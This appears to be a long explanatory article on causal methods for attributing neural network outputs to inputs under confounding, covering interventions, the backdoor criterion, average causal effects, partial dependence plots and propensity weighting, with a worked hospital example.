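# Causal methods for attributing neural network outputs to inputs under confounding

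## What is confounding, and when does it matter for a network whose formula is known?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes numbers, called inputs, and returns a number, called the output or prediction. Training adjusts the constants until the outputs are close to some real-world quantity, called the outcome, across a set of recorded cases. The trained function may contain billions of constants, so reading it reveals little about why a given prediction was high or low. Attribution methods try to explain the prediction by giving each input a number that measures how much it contributes to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that users want to know which inputs mattered and by how much.

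Inputs rarely vary independently. Sicker patients get more treatment, and better-educated people hold different jobs. An input can therefore be associated with high predictions without raising them. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of changing something, the main source of this problem is called confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

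Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, uses a farming example from the statistician William Cochran. Farmers fumigate their soil to control eelworms, and they insist on choosing which plots to fumigate. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which is also a good predictor of this year's. If they treat the worst plots, comparing fumigated with unfumigated plots will wrongly attribute worm damage to the fumigant. Adding more plots won't reduce this bias.

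### A small example

Suppose a hospital has a network that predicts recovery time in days from two inputs. Severity S is 1 for a severe case and 0 for a mild one, and half the patients are severe. Treatment T is 1 for patients who received the treatment and 0 for the rest. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The network's formula is

f = 10 − 2T + 6S

and for 1,000 patients its predictions look like this:

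| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Predicted days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (S = 0) | No (T = 0) | 400 | 10 |
| Mild (S = 0) | Yes (T = 1) | 100 | 8 |
| Severe (S = 1) | No (T = 0) | 100 | 16 |
| Severe (S = 1) | Yes (T = 1) | 400 | 14 |

The average prediction is 12.8 days for the 500 treated patients and 11.2 days for the 500 untreated ones, so treatment is associated with predictions that are 1.6 days longer. But under the formula, changing T from 0 to 1 while holding S fixed lowers every patient's prediction by 2 days.

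Severity accounts for the missing 3.6 days. The treated group is 80% severe and the untreated group 20% severe, and a severe case adds 6 days, so severity adds 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 days to the difference between the groups. Treatment contributes −2 days, which makes the total difference +1.6 days.

This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Treated patients have shorter predictions among both the mild and the severe cases, but longer predictions overall. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces the paradox to papers from 1899 and 1903 and argues that it looks paradoxical only to someone who interprets the numbers causally. Both numbers in the example are correct. An insurer who knows only that a patient was treated should expect a longer prediction. An engineer who wants to know how the treatment input affects the output should get −2, so an attribution method that returns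 +1.6 has answered the insurer's question instead of the engineer's.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Ordinary probability has a notation for the insurer's number but not for the engineer's. The insurer's number is E[f | T = 1], the average prediction among the cases in which T happens to be 1, here 12.8. Pearl emphasizes that we can use the probability calculus to state that symptoms and diseases occur together, but not that symptoms do not cause diseases.

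The usual repair is a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. For the hospital:

S = u

T = 1 if v < 0.2 + 0.6S, and otherwise 0

f = 10 − 2T + 6S

Here u is a fair coin (0 or 1) and v is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of u. They stand for whatever the modeller leaves unexplained, such as a doctor's habits. The equals sign means "takes its value from", so rearranging an equation changes its causal meaning. In Pearl's illustration, a symptom y depends on a disease x through y = βx + noise. Solving this for x is valid algebra, but the result would mean that the symptom causes the disease.

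To avoid such misreadings, people draw a diagram next to the equations, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The hospital's diagram has three arrows: S → T, S → f and T → f. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a drawn arrow only allows for an effect, which may turn out to be zero. The missing arrow from T to S, for example, means that treatment has no influence on how severe the case was.

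An intervention, written do(T = 1), sets T to 1 from outside. In the equations, this means deleting the line for T and writing T = 1 in its place, with every other line left as it was. Severity now has no say in who gets treated, and S is still a fair coin, so

E[f | do(T = 1)] = 10 − 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 11

E[f | do(T = 0)] = 10 + 6 × 0.5 = 13

The difference between the two averages, −2, is the average causal effect (ACE) of T on the output. The observed difference was +1.6 for the same network and patients because severe cases made up 80% of the patients in one average and 20% in the other. Under intervention, they make up 50% in both.

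*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) proves the standard result that association and causation coincide under randomization. If the hospital assigned treatment by coin toss, about half the patients in each group would be severe cases, and the plain comparison would give 11 − 13 = −2. The proof also needs two conditions that can fail. A patient's recorded result must be the one that the assigned value of T produces, and every value of T under study must have some chance of being assigned.

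An input's average causal effect can be zero even when the input matters in every case. Raskutti and colleagues use an example with two independent fair coins and an output that is 1 when exactly one of them shows heads. Fixing either coin leaves the average output at one half, but turning that coin over changes the output every time.

### Adjustment and the backdoor criterion

Very often nobody can toss the coin or set T, and all there is to work with is a table like the one above. The standard remedy is adjustment. Compare treated with untreated patients of the same severity, then average the differences, giving each severity group its share of the whole population. Among mild cases the difference is 8 − 10 = −2, and among severe cases it is 14 − 16 = −2. The average is −2, which is the right answer, and nobody had to intervene on anything to get it. In symbols, the adjustment formula is

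E[f | do(T = t)] = Σ E[f | T = t, S = s] × P(S = s), summed over the values s.

The adjustment formula gives 8 × 0.5 + 14 × 0.5 = 11 for t = 1 and 10 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.5 = 13 for t = 0. The naive average for treated patients uses the same 8 and 14 but weights them by how common each severity is among the treated, which gives 8 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.8 = 12.8. The formula differs from the naive average only in using P(S = s) as the weight instead of P(S = s | T = t). It also requires some treated and some untreated patients at each severity, a condition called overlap.

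S was the obvious variable to adjust for because there was only one candidate. With twenty candidates the choice is much harder, and the intuitive policy of adjusting for everything available is wrong. The backdoor criterion, which Pearl published in the 1990s, settles the matter for anyone who has a diagram. A set of variables is a valid adjustment set for the effect of X on Y if it meets two conditions:

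1. No variable in the set is a descendant of X, meaning something that X affects directly or through other variables.
2. The set blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

A path here is any unbroken sequence of arrows, whichever way they point. A path that has an arrow into X is called a "back-door" path, and it can carry association that doesn't come from X's effect. The hospital example has exactly one such path for T, T ← S → f, and holding S fixed blocks it. The forward path T → f stays open, so the remaining association between T and f is the effect of T on f.

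Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows of the path collide there, as in A → C ← B. A path with a collision is already blocked, and holding fixed C or anything C affects can unblock it. For example, two coins land independently, but once somebody reports that at least one came up tails, a head on one guarantees a tail on the other. The report depends on both outcomes, as C depends on A and B, and holding it fixed creates an association between the coins.

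This affects which variables an analyst should adjust for. In one of Pearl's diagrams, a variable Z₃ affects both X and Y, so the analyst needs to adjust for it. But Z₃ is itself affected by two variables, Z₁, which also affects X, and Z₂, which also affects Y. Adjusting for Z₃ alone closes one back-door path but opens another, which runs from X through Z₁, Z₃ and Z₂ to Y. The analyst therefore has to adjust for Z₁ or Z₂ as well, and either one is enough. Pearl concludes that researchers should be wary of the common habit of conditioning on as many pre-treatment measurements as they can find.

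Raskutti and colleagues illustrate the reason for the rule against adjusting for descendants with a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y, with no noise. Changing X changes Y completely. But among cases with the same M, knowing X adds no information about Y, because the whole effect of X passes through M. Anyone who adjusts for M will therefore wrongly conclude that X does not affect Y.

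The criterion takes the diagram as given, and the diagram does not come from the data. Suppose a second hospital has the same table of 1,000 patients and the same predictions, but a coin flip decides who receives the treatment, and the treatment then makes people ill, so that 80% of treated patients become severe, against 20% of the untreated. In this hospital's diagram, no arrow points into T and S is a descendant of T. Treating everybody would actually lengthen the average prediction by 1.6 days, counting the effect by all routes. No statistical test on the table can distinguish the two hospitals; one has to know whether severity came before treatment. Pearl's general rule is that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test, and more data does not make the conclusion less sensitive to that assumption.

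### Why not just change the input and look?

Epidemiologists have to adjust for confounding because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Someone with access to a network can run it with T = 1, run it again with T = 0 and the other inputs unchanged, and compare the outputs. The formula is known, every cause of the output is an input, and there is no noise, so it's fair to ask why confounding would matter.

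For one class of questions the answer is nothing, provided the analyst averages correctly. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the case by separating two things that usually have the same name: the true feature of the patient and the number that somebody feeds into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal. An intervention on the network breaks the link. The number in the T slot changes and the patient does not. True severity may well have influenced true treatment, but there are no arrows between the slots themselves, only from each slot to the output. So

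E[f | do(T = t)] = E[f(t, S)]

where the average runs over severity as it occurs in the whole population. This is the adjustment formula again, with all the other inputs as the adjustment set. The difference is that f(t, s) no longer needs estimating from patients who happened to have that combination, because one can compute it. Nor does anyone need to know what causes what outside the computer.

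Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, call attribution an inherently causal question. They treat the network as a structural causal model in which each layer's values depend on the layer below. They assume that the inputs do not affect one another, though they may share a hidden common cause. In an image, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, but recolouring one patch would not change the pixels next to it. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) makes the same assumption, attributing any correlation between inputs to unknown outside factors. The stated advantage is that the method then applies to models for which nobody knows how the inputs are causally related.

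Knowing a network's formula protects an analyst from confounding only if the analyst uses it, so the method of averaging over inputs matters. Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example in which the network has two inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the second is irrelevant. In the data the two inputs are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. Suppose an analyst fixes x₂ = 1 and averages over x₁. Averaging only over the cases in which x₂ was actually 1 gives an expected output of 1, compared with one half across all the data, so x₂ appears to have great influence. If the analyst instead averages over all cases, the result is one half whatever value x₂ is given. Their paper was a response to a widely used attribution package whose theoretical justification called for the first kind of averaging.

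It also matters that the formula is known, because several formulas can fit the same data. Suppose the hospital treated every severe patient and no mild one, so that T always equals S. Then 10 − 2T + 6S, 10 + 4S and 10 + 4T give identical predictions for every patient, but switching T on while holding S fixed changes those predictions by −2, 0 and +4 days respectively. Someone with access to the network can easily find out which formula it uses, which is impossible from its predictions on those patients alone.

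Raskutti and colleagues distinguish four senses in which an input can matter. An input has functional relevance if the formula depends on it, statistical relevance if it carries information about the result, predictive relevance if leaving it out makes the best achievable predictions worse, and causal relevance if setting it changes the distribution of the result. Each can occur without some of the others. For example, if two inputs are always equal and the formula is their average, both have functional relevance, but neither has predictive relevance because the other carries the same information.

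Papers partly disagree on whether existing attribution methods are causal. Sarpong and Commey say that most of them, including all those that use gradients (the rate at which the output changes as one input changes), compute associations and become causal only under assumptions that people seldom state. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat a gradient as the limiting case of a causal effect for one individual input, as long as the inputs do not cause one another. If the claim is about the network, the second view looks right, because a gradient measures how the output changes when one input changes and the others are held fixed, which does not depend on the data distribution. If the claim is about the patients a network diagnoses, Sarpong and Commey's warning applies. Janzing and colleagues specify that the output they analyze is a property of the system and not of the external world, where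 the thing the network predicts may even cause its inputs. For example, a network that diagnoses a disease from a fever will change its output when someone edits the temperature, but bringing down a patient's fever need not cure the disease.

### Five situations in which confounding still matters

Changing an input and observing the output is the right method when it is possible and answers the question. In five common situations, it is either impossible or doesn't answer the question.

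1. Only a record of inputs and outputs is available. An auditor may hold a log of past predictions with no means of running the network again, and in the log treatment goes with predictions that are 1.6 days longer.

2. Inputs cause one another. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, describe a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role; in life, status influences the other two, but editing the status number leaves them where they were. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) sets such dependencies aside but notes that they matter once the aim is to advise people on what to change.

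3. The features of interest are concepts and not inputs. In an example from Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, a classifier that should tell sea turtles from tortoises is likely to pick up the blue of the sea, and there is no single input called "sea" to switch off, while in the photographs the sea and the turtle nearly always come together.

4. The units are internal. Two units in the middle of a network take their values from the same layer below, so they can rise and fall together even if only one of them has any effect on the output.

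5. The conclusion concerns the world. The −2 in the hospital's formula describes predictions, and the treatment's effect on actual recovery may be quite different, for instance if doctors withheld it from frail patients and nobody recorded frailty.

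## How is an average causal effect computed from the network itself?

Anyone who can run a network can compute an input's average causal effect by setting that input to a chosen value, averaging the output over the other inputs and comparing the average with a reference value. The usual method comes from Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Later work on causal attribution mostly keeps their definitions, even where it changes the computation.

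### From many layers to one equation

A feedforward network can be treated as a structural causal model with one equation per unit. No units feed into the input layer, so its values come from noise variables that represent whatever produced the data.

Substitution then removes the hidden layers. Suppose the hospital's network has two hidden units, h₁ = T + S and h₂ = S − T, and returns f = 10 + 2h₁ + 4h₂. Substituting h₁ and h₂ into f gives f = 10 − 2T + 6S. A real network yields a far longer expression, but running the network evaluates it without anyone having to write it out. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) and *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) make the same reduction. It loses no information needed to answer questions about only inputs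 and outputs.

### The effect and its baseline

For an input xᵢ set to the value α, Chattopadhyay and colleagues define

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The first term is the interventional expectation, the average output when xᵢ is set to α for everybody. A yes-or-no treatment has a natural reference value, no treatment, but most inputs are continuous and have no natural zero. The second term, the baseline, is therefore the average of the interventional expectation over the input's range, with every value equally likely. If setting the input never changes the average output, the two terms are equal and the ACE is zero at every α. Someone who knows which interventions are realistic can use a different distribution, or a single reference value such as a standard dose.

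In the hospital example, the interventional expectation is 11 days for T = 1 and 13 for T = 0, so the baseline is 12 and the ACE is −1 for treatment and +1 for no treatment. For severity, the expectations are 15 and 9, so the ACEs are +3 and −3. The difference between the ACEs for T = 1 and T = 0 is −2 whatever the baseline, because the baseline cancels. But the ACE of the same treatment in the same network can be −1 or −2 depending on the baseline, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

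### Why the other inputs keep their distribution

Averaging over the other inputs requires knowing their distribution after xᵢ is set. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that setting xᵢ does not change this distribution, assuming that inputs may share hidden causes but do not cause one another.

The proof looks at the paths between xᵢ and any other input xⱼ. There are only two kinds. One runs through a hidden common cause, xᵢ ← U → xⱼ, and the intervention deletes its arrow into xᵢ. The other runs through the output, xᵢ → y ← xⱼ, where two arrows collide, so it is blocked unless somebody holds y fixed. With every path closed, setting xᵢ tells us nothing about xⱼ (their Proposition 2), and it follows that

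P(xⱼ | do(xᵢ = α)) = P(xⱼ)

which is their Corollary 2.1. The hidden causes can be as strong as they like, and the inputs can be heavily correlated, so "independence assumption", the usual name for this condition, is a little misleading: it rules out causal links between inputs and allows statistical ones.

### Averaging over the data, and a shortcut

The corollary suggests a simple procedure, which is to overwrite xᵢ with α in every record, run the network on the altered records and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this procedure and then look for one that needs less computation. It takes one run per record for each value of α, and they also expect the estimate to have a high variance when there are many inputs.

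Computing the average does take time, but the worry about variance seems overstated. The standard error of an average over n independent records is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √n, however many inputs the network has. With 10,000 records, it is 1% of that standard deviation. The computation is also feasible on small tables. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) recompute such averages throughout training, with training sets of 50 to 300 records, in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*.

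The cheaper method replaces the network by a second-order Taylor expansion, a quadratic function that matches the network's value, slopes and curvature at one point. The point is μ, the vector of average inputs with α in position i. Near μ,

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + Σⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ(xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ)

where gⱼ is the slope of the output in input j, and Hⱼₖ, an entry of a matrix called the Hessian, is the rate at which that slope changes as input k changes. Now average both sides. Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the slope terms vanish. Products of deviations average to covariances. What remains is

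E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

Every covariance that involves xᵢ is zero because xᵢ no longer varies. By the corollary, the rest equal the covariances in the training data, so one can compute them once and reuse them for every α.

The covariance term is there because the output at the average input generally differs from the average output. Suppose y = abc, where a and b are both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time, and set c = α. At the average input, a = b = ½, the output is α/4, but the true average is α/2 because ab is 1 half the time. The covariance of a and b is ¼, the second derivative of y with respect to a and b is α, and the pair enters the double sum twice, so the correction is ½ × 2 × α × ¼ = α/4. Adding this to the output at the average input gives exactly α/2.

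For an image with hundreds of pixels the Hessian is itself expensive. But the formula needs only the sum of its entries weighted by the covariances, and there's a way to get the sum without the matrix. Split the covariance matrix into its principal directions, scale each direction by the square root of the variance along it, and call the results v₁, v₂ and so on. The weighted sum equals the total curvature of f along these directions, and the curvature along v is approximately

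[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

for a very small ε. This takes only forward runs of the network. On a network with four hidden layers, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, it cut the time per computation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04, and the results agreed almost perfectly with the exact second-order term. The 3.04 seconds is the cost of the exact term, so the comparison doesn't establish how much faster the shortcut is than plain averaging. Reddy and colleagues later timed the method on recurrent networks for three sets of flight-simulator data. The Taylor formula took 64.5, 69 and 176 minutes, and the shortcut brought these down to 20, 41 and 91. Storing means and covariances in advance for representative cases reduced them further, to 0.13, 20 and 25 minutes, for a slight loss of precision.

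### Where the correction disappears

The derivation assumes that the network is smooth. Many networks use a unit called the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, with kinks where the linear pieces meet. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that the second derivatives of these networks are zero, so methods based on the Hessian find no interactions between inputs. *SmoothHess* (2023) makes the same observation but specifies that the Hessian is zero almost everywhere, since it is undefined at the kinks.

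The correction in the ACE formula is therefore zero, and the formula returns f(μ), the output for one artificial, average case. This can be far from the true average output. Let y = max(0, x + z), where z is −1 or +1 with equal probability. When x goes from −1 to −0.2, the true average output rises from 0 to 0.4, because the output increases when z = +1. The formula sets z to its mean, 0, and gives 0 for both values of x, so it misses the effect of x entirely.

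To measure interactions, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU after training with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as β grows. *SmoothHess* instead smooths the network's output with random noise. Either method would make the ACE correction non-zero, but not necessarily accurate. In the example above, the true average at x = 0 is 0.5. With SoftPlus, the corrected formula gives 0.60 for β = 2, 1.32 for β = 10 and 2.53 for β = 20, so the estimate gets worse as the smoothed network gets closer to the original. Plain averaging gives 0.5 without smoothing, and it looks like the better choice for ReLU networks whenever it is computationally feasible.

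### Curves instead of single numbers

Computing an interventional expectation for every possible input value would be slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute it at evenly spaced values of α and fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to the results. Bayesian model selection chooses the polynomial's degree, which guards against an overly complex curve. Integrating the polynomial over the input's range gives the baseline, and the ACE at any α is the polynomial's value there minus the baseline. Where the fit is very uncertain, computing more points improves it.

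Each point the causal regressor passes through is an average under intervention, so it slopes downwards by 2 days. An ordinary regression of the hospital's predictions on treatment alone also has one input, but it is fitted to observed data and would find +1.6 days.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive ACE*, use the ACE to train a classifier. They compute the ACE of every internal feature of an image, relative to the uniform baseline, and penalise the classifier if these effects differ between images of the same class. They want the classifier to rely on the same features when the style of the images changes.

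### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. If its outputs are not fed back in, one can unroll it into a long feedforward network and proceed as before. But a network that predicts a trajectory often uses its output at one step as its input at the next. Changing an early input then changes later inputs, so the corollary no longer holds.

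For each training sequence, the method keeps everything before the chosen step, sets the chosen input to α, and lets the network generate what follows. It then computes the means and covariances for the Taylor formula from these simulated sequences instead of the original data. This requires one pass through the training data for every value of α. Since the network has by then already run on all the sequences, averaging its outputs directly would take little extra work, and it's not obvious what the Taylor formula still saves. A separate rule limits how many earlier steps need examining by estimating how far back an input can still affect the output.

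### A product, and what the average leaves out

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use y = ab to argue against integrated gradients, a popular method that explains one prediction at a time. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, averages the output's slope in each input along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the input has moved. From the baseline (2, 2), the calculation for a = 3 is

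at (3, 5): (3 − 2) × average of b from 2 to 5 = 3.5

at (3, 100): (3 − 2) × average of b from 2 to 100 = 51

The shares of a and b add up to the change in output, which is 3.5 + 7.5 = 11 in one case and 51 + 245 = 296 in the other. Chattopadhyay and colleagues find this result misleading because a's attribution rises from 3.5 to 51 due to b, even though a has the same value and baseline in both cases.

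The ACE of a does not depend on the value of b in a particular case. Setting a = 3 gives an average output of 3 × E[b]. If b averages 5 and a ranges from 0 to 4, that average output is 15, the baseline is 2 × 5 = 10, and the ACE is 15 − 10 = 5.

Whether that is an advantage depends on the question. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second. Someone who wants to know why the second prediction is 300 will want to know about the increase of 100, but the ACE averages it away. An answer that changes with b is no use to someone asking what the network generally does with a. The two coins in the previous section are the extreme case, where each coin matters every time but has an average effect of zero. ACEs also need not add up to the prediction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues deliberately give up that property because they aim to measure causal strength, not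 divide up a total.

### What the experiments found

The first test used the standard Iris data, which contains flower measurements from three species. In the regressors for a small ReLU network, short, narrow petals favoured setosa, moderate ones versicolor and large ones virginica. For petal width, the regions with a strong positive effect matched the thresholds of a decision tree trained on the same data. This match is reassuring but weak evidence, since the species are easy to tell apart and a scatter plot shows the same pattern. The network also does not meet the smoothness assumption, so the covariance correction contributed nothing unless the class scores pass through a smooth final step.

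The most informative experiment uses artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers lie around +1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest are noise around zero. A small recurrent network learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. All three numbers carry information by construction, and integrated gradients gave each a positive share. The third number's ACE was zero, which looks like a mistake.

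To find out, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced one number at a time with noise around zero and counted how many of a million predictions changed:

| Number replaced | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| First | 1,956 |
| Second | 9 |
| Third | 0 |

The network had never used the third number, which was associated with the output only through the class. The causal method showed this, but the gradient method did not. The check supports the sizes of the attributions less well. The ACE map scored the second number above the first (0.72 against 0.48), yet replacing the first changed over 200 times as many predictions. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average shift in the output and the other counts changed labels. Replacing even the first number changed only 0.2% of predictions, presumably because the network could usually rely on the second.

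A realistic test used a recurrent network trained on NASA flight recordings and examined a landing on a slippery runway, where the pilot could not brake in time. The aim was to find what drove the network's prediction of sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. The ACE pointed to sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds, which fits the flight recorder report. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and integrated gradients did not clearly separate the two flights. The test covers only one flight of each kind, though, and the report describes what happened to the aeroplane, which may not be what the network relied on.

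The last experiment used a network that draws digits. Ten switches choose the digit and ten continuous inputs control its style. Two of the style inputs had visible effects in the images, one rotating the digit and the other scaling it. The inputs came from a known distribution, so the averages were computed by direct sampling instead of the Taylor formula. The switches had to be handled differently because exactly one is on at a time. Turning one on turns the other nine off, so they can't keep their old distribution.

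### Partial dependence is the backdoor formula

Plain averaging was already in use under another name, the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. For each value x of one input, it shows the average of f(x, C) over the data, where C is all the other inputs. This average is the interventional expectation from the previous pages, and the ACE is the same curve shifted to average zero over the input's range.

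Claes and colleagues work out what the curve recovers in two simple cases. If the network is a sum, f = h(x) + r(C), the curve is h(x) plus a constant. If it is a product, f = h(x) × r(C), the curve is h(x) times the average of r(C). For y = ab, the curve for a is a straight line with slope E[b]. A companion plot called individual conditional expectation draws one line per record before averaging, which makes it easy to see the variation that an ACE hides. In this example, each line's slope would be that record's value of b, such as 5 or 100.

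Friedman introduced the plot to visualise models, with no causal claim. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that his formula is identical to Pearl's. Let Y be the real outcome, such as the patient's actual recovery time. If C is a valid adjustment set for the effect of X on Y, the adjustment formula averages E[Y | X = x, C = c] over the population's values of C. A network trained to predict Y approximates the average outcome for given inputs, so f(x, c) ≈ E[Y | X = x, C = c]. Substituting f gives

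E[Y | do(X = x)] ≈ Σ f(x, c) × P(C = c),

and the right-hand side is the partial dependence plot.

So the same curve can describe either the network's output or the world, but using it to describe the world requires much more. Describing the network's output requires no assumption about hidden confounders because, as Kancheti and colleagues note, every direct cause of the output is observed. To interpret the curve as a description of the world, Zhao and Hastie require a model close to the true law and enough knowledge of the causal diagram to check the backdoor criterion. Partial dependence averages over *all* the other inputs, so the criterion is violated if even one of them is a descendant of X.

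The two hospitals of the previous section have the same table and the same network, so they get the same plot, which falls from 13 days to 11. In the first hospital, if the network is accurate and there are no other common causes, treatment shortens recovery by 2 days. In the second, where treatment makes people ill, the plot has the wrong sign for the total effect because it leaves out treatment's effect through severity. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove more generally that partial dependence plots show direct effects on the prediction.

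Zhao and Hastie apply their causal interpretation to housing data from 506 areas around Boston, asking how air pollution affects prices. They assume that pollution causes none of the other recorded variables, such as crime or distance to the centre, and that these variables block all the back-door paths. Partial dependence plots from three kinds of model suggest that prices barely respond to nitric oxides until a concentration of about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie do not settle whether the drop is causal or due to confounding that the recorded variables miss. In data on online news, articles with strongly worded titles get up to 30% more shares in the raw comparison, but the partial dependence plot, which adjusts for other variables, shows a difference of at most 10%. That remaining difference is causal only if the adjustment set was complete. Zhao and Hastie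 recommend using such plots to generate hypotheses for a proper study.

### What the independence assumption rules out

Reddy and colleagues' main criticism of the 2019 method is that when inputs cause one another, it captures their direct effects but sets all indirect ones to zero. In an example from Kancheti and colleagues, owning a dog lowers a person's body mass index by getting them to walk more. If the network takes both dog ownership and miles walked as inputs, the method's ACE for dog ownership leaves out the effect of the extra walking.

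Ignoring the links between inputs also makes it harder to find which inputs to change. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) deleted all these links, then searched for the smallest sets of inputs that cause a prediction. Three quarters of the sets it found worked as interventions but were larger than necessary, because with the links in place, changing fewer inputs would have changed the others as well.

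Some inputs cannot vary separately even in principle. Loftus and colleagues mention a model that takes population, GDP and GDP per person. Changing one while holding the other two fixed gives a combination that no country could have. The network will still return a number for it, as it will for any combination of inputs absent from its training data.

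## Can effects be estimated from a record of inputs and outputs alone?

Overwriting an input and rerunning the network gives the input's average causal effect directly, but an auditor who has only a log of past predictions can't do this. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, propose analyzing such a log as an epidemiologist would analyze hospital records. They run a separate analysis for each input, treating it as the treatment, the other inputs as the patient's background characteristics and the network's output as the response. They estimate the treatment's effect with standard methods for observational data.

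The method doesn't use the network's layers or constants, so in principle it applies to any predictor. An input receives a non-zero attribution only if its estimated effect differs from zero at the 5% significance level. A drawback is that the attribution depends on the length of the log, since a small but real effect may count as zero in a short log but not in a longer one.

### What has to be true of the log

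For each case, the approach defines a possible output for every value the treatment could have taken. The log contains only one of these outputs, and filling in the rest requires four assumptions.

Consistency means that the recorded output is the one the recorded treatment value produces. A network that always returns the same output for the same inputs meets this condition automatically.

The second assumption is that one case's treatment does not affect another case's output. It can fail in a vaccine trial, where vaccinated people protect their neighbours, but it holds for a network that processes each case separately.

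The third assumption is no unmeasured confounding, which is often the one epidemiologists worry about most. It holds for a network's output whenever the log contains every input, because holding the other inputs fixed blocks every back-door path.

The remaining condition is overlap, which requires every value of the studied input to occur at every setting of the others. Nothing about a network guarantees this. For continuous treatments, Khademi and Honavar require the treatment's density, given the other inputs, to be non-negative. The density must instead be greater than zero, since every density is non-negative. When all the inputs are recorded, adjustment can solve confounding, but whether it works depends on overlap.

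### Inverse-propensity weighting

Weighting is a rearrangement of the adjustment formula:

E[f | do(T = t)] = Σ f(t, s) × P(S = s)

The log's treated patients have the wrong mix of severities, but weights can correct it. By the definition of conditional probability, P(S = s) = P(T = t, S = s) / P(T = t | S = s). Substituting this gives

E[f | do(T = t)] = Σ f(t, s) × P(T = t, S = s) / P(T = t | S = s)

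The first probability is how often the combination occurs in the log. The second is the propensity score, the probability of the treatment value given the adjustment set. The method is therefore to take the records with T = t, weight each by 1 divided by its propensity score, and average.

In the hospital's log, the propensity score for treatment is 0.8 among severe patients and 0.2 among mild ones, so the probabilities of no treatment are 0.2 and 0.8.

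| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Propensity score | Weight | Weighted patients | Predicted days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | No | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 | 10 |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 | 8 |
| Severe | No | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 500 | 16 |
| Severe | Yes | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 500 | 14 |

Each treated mild patient counts five times because such patients are rare in the log. After weighting, half the patients in both the treated and untreated groups are severe, as they would be if the hospital had assigned treatment by coin toss. The weighted averages are 11 days with treatment and 13 without. The difference of −2 days matches the result of intervening on the network.

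The weights grow as overlap shrinks. Suppose doctors treated 99% of severe patients and 1% of mild ones. Five treated mild patients would then represent 500. That does no harm in this example, because all five have the same prediction. In a network with twenty inputs, the five would also differ in age, body weight and other inputs, and the estimate would depend heavily on which five were treated.

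### Continuous inputs

A dose in milligrams has no probability of being exactly 25, so a density takes the place of the propensity score. The usual weight is

w = p(t) / p(t | s)

where p(t) is the density of the dose among all patients and p(t | s) its density among patients with the same other inputs. Multiplying the joint density p(t, s) by this weight gives p(t) × p(s). In the weighted log, dose and severity are therefore independent, and a regression of the output on the dose is no longer confounded.

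For example, suppose doses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 mg, around a mean of 10 mg for mild patients and 20 mg for severe ones. At 25 mg, a severe patient has a weight of 0.51 and a mild one has a weight of 27.8. The weights depend on the far tail of a distribution that the analyst has to estimate, so a small error in the assumed shape can change them greatly.

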